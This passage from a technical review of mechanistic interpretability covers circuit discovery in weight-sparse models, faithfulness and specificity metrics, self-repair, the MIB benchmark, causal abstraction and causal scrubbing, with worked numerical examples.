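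They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons and similar small units, and its edges are nonzero weights. A pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep by minimising task loss and circuit size together, and fixed every other node at its average activation. At equal task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on its task.

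The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Together, these components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they can't be involved in much else.

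Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, a nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, which is high enough. If the list grows to 100 tokens, the average drops to 0.02 and the circuit wrongly closes the list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the circuit's low loss, because the prediction was about new inputs and the unpruned model.

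Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so this approach won't produce frontier models. To study existing dense models, they trained sparse ones alongside them, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. In one test, they changed a quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They describe these results as preliminary.

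### Circuits that pruning creates

Weight-sparse training removes the need for a transcoder, but the pruned circuit is still a substitute for the full model. Choosing what to delete can create behaviour that the model doesn't have. Suppose four nodes add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to a logit difference, for a total of zero. Deleting the two negative nodes gives +5, and deleting the two positive ones gives −5, so a search over deletions could produce a circuit that favours either answer.

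A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the method on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. Four further tests suggested that they could still be unfaithful:

- **A nonsense task.** The normal task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher changed the target words to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense target a probability of around 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes.
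- **Attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In a pruned circuit for the real task, the same head attended equally to every token. This worked because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal except on names, which wasn't true of everything the head read in the full model.
- **The role of single nodes.** One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. Another told questions from statements only after pruning.
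- **New inputs.** In a different task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Every pruning example paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random choices, 77 reached the target loss, and many of their circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender pairs.

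Part of the problem was the model's final normalisation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation scales up whatever remains, and a few nodes can have much more influence than in the full model. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It improved the circuits' answers on same-gender pairs in the larger of two models but made them worse in the smaller one, so it isn't a complete fix.

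These tests don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. The replication used other models and tasks, and it set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that matching a pronoun to a name would have taken about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had warned that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces a deleted node's activation with values from other inputs. The bracket circuit is still supported by a successful prediction about the full model. The 16-fold difference in size is harder to interpret because it measures how small a circuit pruning can find, not whether the full model uses that circuit.

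Some evidence for sparse weights doesn't depend on pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time in Gao and colleagues' model and in a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on stories. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

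## Scoring a circuit

Researchers most often score a circuit by keeping it, ablating everything else, and measuring how much of the model's output remains. The score depends heavily on the ablation method. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model needs the circuit, or whether the circuit does anything specific to the task. Pruning can also produce a small circuit that reaches the right answer through a computation the full model doesn't use.

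### The faithfulness score

The usual score is the one that Marks and colleagues used for their feature circuits. With $m$ for the output measure, $M$ for the full model and $\emptyset$ for the model with everything ablated, it is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Suppose the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 1, and three components add 3, 1 and −1 to it, so the full model has a logit difference of 4:

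| Circuit | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 4 | 1 |
| First and second | 5 | 1.33 |
| First and third | 3 | 0.67 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The first circuit scores exactly 1 because the two components it leaves out cancel each other out. The second scores above 1 because it leaves out the component that works against the answer.

### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Of the circuit's 26 attention heads, some detect the repeated name, others reduce attention from the last position to that name, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

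Researchers judge such a circuit by four properties:

- Sufficiency: the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. The faithfulness score measures this.
- Necessity: removing the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour.
- Completeness: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the same group of heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked that the two still behaved alike.
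- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every head, there should be some group of other heads whose removal makes that head matter.

The last two tests remove groups because of backups. Suppose a model gives the right answer if at least one of heads 1 and 2 works, and head 3 does nothing:

| Circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
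| Heads 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Heads 1, 2 and 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first circuit is incomplete because removing head 1 leaves it empty, while the full model without head 1 still answers correctly through head 2. In the second circuit, head 2 looks superfluous until head 1 is removed.

The IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. By Wang and colleagues' own tests it was not fully complete.

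### The same circuit with different scores

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the test. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages over prompts that contain three different names, treated each token position separately, and did not subtract a fully ablated baseline. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways.

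One choice is between nodes and edges. Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces only what one later component receives from it. As Hanna and colleagues write it, the input to a component $v$ in an edge test is

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z_u$ is the current output of $u$, and $z'_u$ is its output on the altered prompt. The IOI circuit scored much higher with edge ablation. With edges at specific token positions, the median was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test comes closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed.

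The score also depends on how activations are replaced. Replacing them with values from a single altered prompt (resampling) gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. Ablating at every token position lowered it.

The score also changed when Miller and colleagues changed the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2/2.25 = 0.89$. Dividing first gives 0.75 and 2, which average to 1.38. Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the second calculation, and some scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so a circuit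 that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual prompts.

Finally, the score depends on the output measure. An ablation that lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.1 cuts it by 97.5% but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the right answer still ranks first.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges. Other choices define what the circuit is supposed to explain. Replacing activations with zeros removes everything, while replacing them with averages or resampled values removes only what varies between the prompts. The IOI circuit therefore has to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all if the ablation uses zeros, but only what selects the right name if it uses averages over similar sentences. A faithfulness score means little unless the ablation is described with it.

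### Self-repair

Necessity is hard to measure because a model can compensate for damage while it runs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have trained it to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was imperfect, but it occurred for many heads in later layers.

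Suppose a name mover contributes 3 to the logit difference, a later "negative" head contributes −1, and a backup head contributes nothing, for a total of 2. When the name mover is ablated, the negative head has less to suppress and contributes −0.2, while the backup head contributes 1.2, so the total is now 1. The measured effect of the ablation is therefore 1, a third of what the name mover contributed directly. The negative head accounts for 0.8 of the 2 units of repair, or 40%, and the backup head accounts for the rest. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured almost the same share in GPT-2. After the three main name movers were ablated, reduced suppression by two negative heads explained 39% of the repair.

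In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can distort a ranking. When they replaced one group of heads at a time, the backup name movers had a larger effect on the IOI task than the main name movers (0.74 against 0.14). They then held some later components at their original values so that these could not react, and averaged over different choices of which ones to hold. The main name movers now had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

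Holding later components fixed also blocks any legitimate effect that passes through them. In a method for finding circuits, holding every later head fixed made the circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing many heads together worked better.

### The circuit track of MIB

Researchers could hardly compare methods for finding circuits because there were so many ways to run the test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardizes the prompts, the altered prompts and the measure. Its circuit track uses IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks all the edges or components of a model. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes from the top of the ranking, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, resamples everything outside the circuit, and plots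 faithfulness against circuit size.

Two areas summarise the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Here are two invented methods, with four sizes instead of ten:

| Share of the model in the circuit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
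| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.75 |

Method B's circuits favour the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, which gives the method the better CPR score but the worse CMD score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition built around the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including its mistakes. CMD is the better measure of faithfulness.

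In the original results, integrated gradients did best on average, with CMDs between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random edges. Integrated gradients approximates the effect of patching each edge. Actually patching each edge scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for actual patching because it requires so much computation. They add that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many at once.

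Later entries improved on this. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined the scores of several methods and had the best CPR and CMD on the leaderboard in October 2025. In tests by Arora and colleagues, relevance patching had a better CMD than the original methods on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second-best CMD on the other two. Matryoshka Attribution currently has the best CPR, at 5.6.

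Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how much of that lead comes from circuits outscoring the full model. They compared Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, which looks for the sets of components that do the most damage when replaced together. On the benchmark's public test data, with whole components as the units, Matryoshka Attribution kept its lead on CPR, mostly through scores above 1. Its average CMD works out to 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random edges score better than 0.92, although that comparison is loose because edges and whole components are different units.

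Matryoshka Attribution can still be a good way to find small circuits. Both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, so the step from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as the step from 50% to 51%, where nearly any ranking has recovered the behaviour. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking gains about 0.25 in CPR from its last step. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a logarithmic scale and gave no credit above 1, Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner on faithfulness because its circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes. The best current method therefore depends on which summary score is used.

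### Models with known circuits

None of these scores shows whether a circuit is correct. Testing that requires a model whose circuit is already known, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to get one for a real language model. Researchers therefore build artificial models by writing a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and using a compiler called Tracr to turn it into weights. Compiled weights look nothing like trained ones, so for the InterpBench collection, researchers trained new transformers to keep the programs' circuits while their weights became more like those of ordinary models. This doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied the same training to 30 further programs, and only 8 passed its check.

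Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind for IOI. They measured how often a random edge of the true circuit ranks above a random edge outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing:

| Method | Known circuit |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, path through each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Plain gradient | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, path through the inputs | 0.71 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 |

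The version of integrated gradients that did best overall on the language models comes third here, and real patching does worse than guessing. One artificial model is too little to rank methods by, but this result suggests that high faithfulness does not guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Finding most of the right components does not guarantee faithfulness either, because the circuit can still lack an essential connection. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from the plain gradient and from integrated gradients both overlapped heavily with hand-made circuits, yet the plain-gradient circuits were less faithful.

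Even a compiled model may not have one correct circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model that reports, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are an "x". One attention head has a direct edge from the input and uses only the token positions it carries. Positions are the same in every prompt of equal length, so resampling the edge changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the model. An earlier study had treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct one and found that three search methods failed to recover it fully. Those methods all used resampling or an approximation to it. All three were perfect when they were adapted to rank edges and measured against the circuit needed under resampling.

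### Does the circuit belong to the task?

Removing a circuit may ruin a task only because it ruins everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. If replacing a circuit removes 90% of the effect on its own task and an average of 50% on the others, its specificity is 0.4. They tested this on attention heads in three models and five tasks. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations, with more weight on small circuits:

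| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Specificity | Lowest specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

A negative value means the circuit harmed the other tasks more than its own. Matryoshka Attribution trains circuits to work when everything else is replaced, while JuntaLearner trains them so that replacing them does damage. This probably explains why Matryoshka Attribution is relatively stronger on sufficiency. JuntaLearner is hardly better than patching one head at a time, though on Llama-3.1-8B it took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

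The most thorough study of this question is by Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters (two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3-4B) and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a science exam. They scored units with both integrated gradients and relevance patching. The units were either components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or single MLP neurons. For each model and task, the procedure was:

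1. For each of 1,000 examples, take the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit.
2. Put every unit that appears in at least half of these circuits into the task circuit.
3. Measure reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.
4. Set the task circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.
5. Do the same with a random set of units from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

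The last step controls for lost capacity, since removing a tenth of a model's units lowers accuracy whichever units are removed. Necessity is the control's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model without the circuit, divided by the accuracy of the intact model. If the intact model gets 90% right, the control 80% and the model without the circuit 20%, necessity is $60/90 = 0.67$. Specificity is the fall in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average fall from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

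| Units and method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the model, practically no unit would appear in half of them and reuse would be near zero. So the components do recur. But with integrated gradients, removing another task's circuit, such as the one for addition, harms a task about as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but the neurons that recur make up only a few percent of those each example uses. Repeating the experiment with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

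Much of the result for components comes from the MLP blocks. In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit with a tenth of the components has 24, and integrated gradients selects nearly all of them from the model's 26 MLP blocks, whatever the task, so high reuse and low specificity are almost unavoidable. The control is also weak there, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to match it. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more attention heads, but two tasks' circuits still shared nearly half of their combined components, and the specificity gap was still close to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the token that marks the start of the text.

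Vaidyanathan and colleagues had the same problem. In GPT-2, replacing only the first MLP block destroyed performance on every task, so they left MLP blocks out of their tests of necessity and specificity. Their better results on specificity therefore apply only to attention heads.

Li and Subramani also removed only the components that two task circuits did not share. For most tasks, this harmed performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

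A model that reuses few neurons across examples may still solve them all the same way. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma-2-2B with SAE features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent (average reuse was 17%, against 9% for neurons). On IOI, removing the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. A single mechanism that handles "Mary" and "Tom" through different features would produce this pattern.

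The two attribution methods also selected different units. For the same model and task, their component circuits shared on average only 23% of their combined members, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. Part of the difference between the methods may come from the direction of the test. Li and Subramani computed relevance patching's coefficients on the altered prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring a component (denoising), and noising and denoising are known to find different parts of a circuit. Whatever the cause, someone who runs only one of these methods can't treat the result as *the* circuit for the task.

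### Editing and monitoring a circuit

Editing a whole MLP block to change one behaviour will probably change others. Editing neurons or SAE features is more targeted, but a list compiled from many examples may miss the ones that determine the output in a particular case, as on IOI. Likewise, a monitor on a component circuit would trigger on almost any task, while a monitor on the few recurring neurons could miss most of the computation it is meant to track.

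Before relying on a circuit for either purpose, it makes sense to measure how removing it affects unrelated tasks and to check whether a second attribution method also finds it. Li and Subramani used short tasks and small models, so larger models might separate tasks more cleanly. Their results also apply less directly to methods that change a direction in activation space, because many directions can share one component but be used for different tasks.

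## Testing a stated algorithm against a network

A circuit shows which heads and neurons matter for a task, but not what they compute. To find out, a researcher can propose an algorithm, such as adding three numbers by computing $x + y$ first and then adding $z$. If the network follows this algorithm, replacing the activations that hold $x + y$ with those from another input should change the answer in a way the researcher can calculate beforehand. The test needs limits on how the researcher may read the algorithm's variables from the activations, because practically any algorithm can pass without them.

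### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues set out the theory behind this test in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), building on work by Beckers and Halpern. The theory needs a network $N$, an algorithm $A$ whose steps are named variables, and a map $\tau$ that translates activations into values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and translating give the same result in either order:

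$$\tau\big(N(b;\ h_S \leftarrow h_S(s))\big) = A\big(b;\ S \leftarrow S(s)\big)$$

On the left, we run the network on a base input $b$, replace the activations that hold the variable $S$ with their values from a source input $s$, and translate the result. On the right, we make the same change to $S$ in the algorithm.

Take two networks that both output $h_1 + h_2$. One computes $h = (x+y,\ z)$ and the other computes $h = (x,\ y+z)$. Both add correctly on every ordinary input. We now test the claim that $h_1$ holds $x+y$. With base $(1, 2, 3)$ and source $(4, 5, 7)$, the source value of $x+y$ is 9, so the answer after the swap should be $9 + 3 = 12$. Here are this pair and three more:

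| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Network storing $x+y$ | Network storing $y+z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (2, 1, 4) | (3, 1, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (0, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 7) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| (6, 0, 2) | (1, 4, 4) | 7 | 7 | 3 |

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted output, as a graded measure of causal abstraction. IIA is 100% for the network that stores $x+y$ and 25% for the other network, which gives the predicted output only for the pair where both inputs have the same $y$.

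IIA is weaker than the full definition because it tests only a sample of the possible swaps and checks only the final output. A low score is evidence only against the place the researcher tested, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong places can miss a structure the network has. DAS, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reduces this risk by searching for the right place.

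### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually give a variable a new value and check that the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead keeps the variable's value and checks that the model's performance stays the same. Suppose the hypothesis is that one activation represents only whether the first input number is greater than 3. If that number is 5, replacing the activation with one from an input whose first number is 8 should preserve performance. Anything irrelevant under the hypothesis gets its value from a random input.

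The procedure works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements at once, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. Researchers then compare the average loss across these runs with the original model's.

Scrubbing rejects the false claim about the network that stores $y+z$. Under the hypothesis, on the input $(1, 2, 3)$, $h_1$ holds $x+y = 3$ and $h_2$ holds $z = 3$. We can therefore replace $h_1$ with its value on $(3, 0, 8)$, where $x+y$ is also 3, and $h_2$ with its value on $(7, 4, 3)$, where $z$ is also 3. In the network that stores $y+z$, the replacement values are 3 and 7, so the output is 10 instead of 6. In the network that stores $x+y$, both are 3 and the output stays 6.

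*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) ran a larger version of this test on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. The scrubbed loss was 0 for the correct order and for the order with the first two digits swapped, which has the same partial sums. The loss was higher for other orders and grew with the number of steps they got wrong.

The method also exposed weaknesses in accounts of trained models. An induction head continues repeated text, so after "A B … A" it promotes "B". In the simple account, the head looks for an earlier token that follows a copy of the current one. When Redwood Research tested this account in a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of the performance. After revisions that included letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, the account recovered 86%. For a model that checks whether brackets are balanced, Redwood's most detailed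 account recovered 72%, while two less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%.

### A false hypothesis that passes

Scrubbing can miss an error if the replacements help on some inputs as much as they hurt on others. Suppose the inputs are three random bits, the right answer is $2c + (a \text{ XOR } b)$, and an imperfect model outputs $2c + a$, but someone claims it outputs $2c + b$. Scrubbing then replaces the activation that actually holds $a$ with its value on a random input with the same $b$. The new value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while the term $2c$ is unaffected.

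| $a$, $b$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | Model's value | Squared error | Average squared error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after, so the false hypothesis appears to recover all of the model's performance. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* found that this kind of cancellation arises mainly when the model makes many mistakes.

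Readers of that post suggested two remedies. One is to compare losses input by input, which here reveals an average change of 0.5. The other is to use the most damaging permitted replacements, which raises the average error to 1.

A hypothesis can also pass because it is vague. The hypothesis that a program compares $x_0$ with $x_1$ directly will pass even if the program compares $1/x_0$ with $1/x_1$, since for positive numbers the results always correspond. As with the two sorting algorithms, a hypothesis can distinguish such programs only if it specifies intermediate steps. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

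Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research later commented that the negative results had helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. In his view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model, and researchers should judge their methods by how well they do on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of tiny models, including one that does modular addition, had held up well under causal scrubbing.

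### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

In the addition example, we said in advance that $h_1$ holds $x+y$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a researcher may instead use any invertible map $\phi$ to find the variables. A swap then transforms the activation with $\phi$, replaces some of the resulting numbers with those from another input, and transforms back with $\phi^{-1}$. Their theorem has five assumptions:

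1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for every variable, in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

The theorem says that for every algorithm that solves the task, there are maps under which all swaps between inputs give the algorithm's output.

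The proof builds such a map, which we can illustrate with a network that stores three whole numbers $(x, y, z)$ and then adds them. Assumptions 1 and 2 let us assign a unique code number to each activation that an input produces, say 17 for $(1, 2, 3)$ and 52 for $(4, 5, 7)$. The map $\phi$ writes this code in all three places, turning these activations into $(17, 17, 17)$ and $(52, 52, 52)$. We can then recover the whole input from any one place, and therefore the value of any variable computed from the input.

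Swapping the first place gives $(52, 17, 17)$, which no ordinary input produces, so we can choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. To support the algorithm $(x+y)+z$, we pick an unused activation that adds up to $9 + 3 = 12$, such as $(0.5, 4.2, 7.3)$. To support $(x+z)+y$, we pick one that adds up to $11 + 2 = 13$. Assumption 3 guarantees that a suitable activation exists. Repeating this for every possible swap gives a perfect score for whichever algorithm we chose, because we built its answers into the map.

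The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, and in a small trained network they found no two of 1.28 million inputs with the same activations. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. It also doesn't show whether anyone could learn a suitable map from data, only that one exists.

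### Perfect scores on networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activation as in DAS, and nonlinear maps, which are reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

One task was to decide whether two equalities, $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$, are both true or both false. In a small trained network, linear maps found the two equalities in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. They also reached over 80% in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

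The other main task, the Mary and John one, used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave it to John") or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% in models with random weights. The researchers could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task.

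A model that can't do the task can still score well because these tests count only runs with a swap. In each of those runs, the map can change the activation to one that makes the model output the required name. Reporting the model's accuracy without swaps next to its IIA would at least expose these cases.

For the equality task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that copies $x_1$ and does everything else in one step, but the score stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. When they trained a map on 1,000 examples, it fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million examples it fitted at most 55%. The map that the theorem guarantees was apparently too complicated for the network they were training.

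### Is there a good reason to require linear maps?

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, because the map in the proof is highly nonlinear and a rotation can't store a separate answer for every swap. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map's score was close to perfect from the start.

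Networks with a known algorithm give further support. Sutter and colleagues used a task with the answer ($p$ AND $q$) OR ($q$ AND $r$), where each letter stands for an equality. A network could compute the two ANDs first, or compute $q$ and ($p$ OR $r$) and combine them with an AND. The researchers trained one network to follow each method. They used a technique from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which trains a network to give the right answers after swaps. The table shows the approximate IIA in the layer where training had placed the variables:

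| Network's algorithm | Map | IIA, two ANDs first | IIA, $q$ and ($p$ OR $r$) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs first | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| Two ANDs first | Nonlinear | 100% | nearly 100% |
| $q$ and ($p$ OR $r$) first | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| $q$ and ($p$ OR $r$) first | Nonlinear | 100% | 100% |

Only the linear map identifies the right algorithm. But training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map can always recover it. The experiment shows that linear maps work when variables have a linear code, but not how often ordinary networks use one.

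A linear test can miss a variable that the network uses. Suppose $h = (p,\ pq)$, with $p$ and $q$ each equal to 1 or −1. A later block with ReLUs could recover $q$ from these two numbers, but no linear swap can reliably change $q$ without changing $p$. A circle, such as the one for the days of the week, doesn't cause this problem, because it lies in a plane and a linear map can swap the whole plane.

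Such cases are hard to judge. In the third layer of the equality network, the network might encode the two equalities nonlinearly, or it might already have merged them into the answer and left only traces that a powerful map can detect. The distances between activations slightly favour merging. In the third layer, the closest activations with different answers were about six times as far apart as the closest ones with different equality values. In the first layer, they were only about twice as far apart.

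The earlier argument for linear features justifies restricting the researcher's map to linear ones where the network itself reads the variable with a linear map. Elsewhere, the restriction is mainly a convenient way to keep the researcher's map from performing the computation being attributed to the network. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis but say that they can't justify this formally. They also found linear maps that scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Because of this, and because DAS tends to exaggerate effects, a high score from a linear map still needs other support. A low score is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

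### Testing on inputs the map has not seen

Another reply is that a map that has memorised answers should fail on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the nonlinear map failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map stayed perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. For this task, testing on new names distinguished the trained model from the random one without requiring the map to be linear.

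Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal the problem, because a map that computes a variable can work on them just as well as one that finds the variable in the network. In the equality task, the test inputs were freshly drawn vectors, and the nonlinear map still scored over 80% on the random network, probably because the network kept enough information about its input for the map to compute the equalities. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights gives a useful baseline, much as control tasks do for probes.

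### Charging for complexity

Researchers could also allow nonlinear maps but penalize an explanation for the complexity of its map. People who work on probes have tried this for years without agreeing on how large the penalty should be.

Gauderis and colleagues propose counting the bits needed to describe a model's parts and connections, then adding the bits needed to translate those parts into human terms. A new way of dividing up the model is an improvement only if it lowers the total. Suppose it shortens the description from 500 bits to 300 but lengthens the translation from 200 to 450. The total rises from 700 to 750, so the old division was better. A map with a separate entry for every swap would require an extremely large number of bits.

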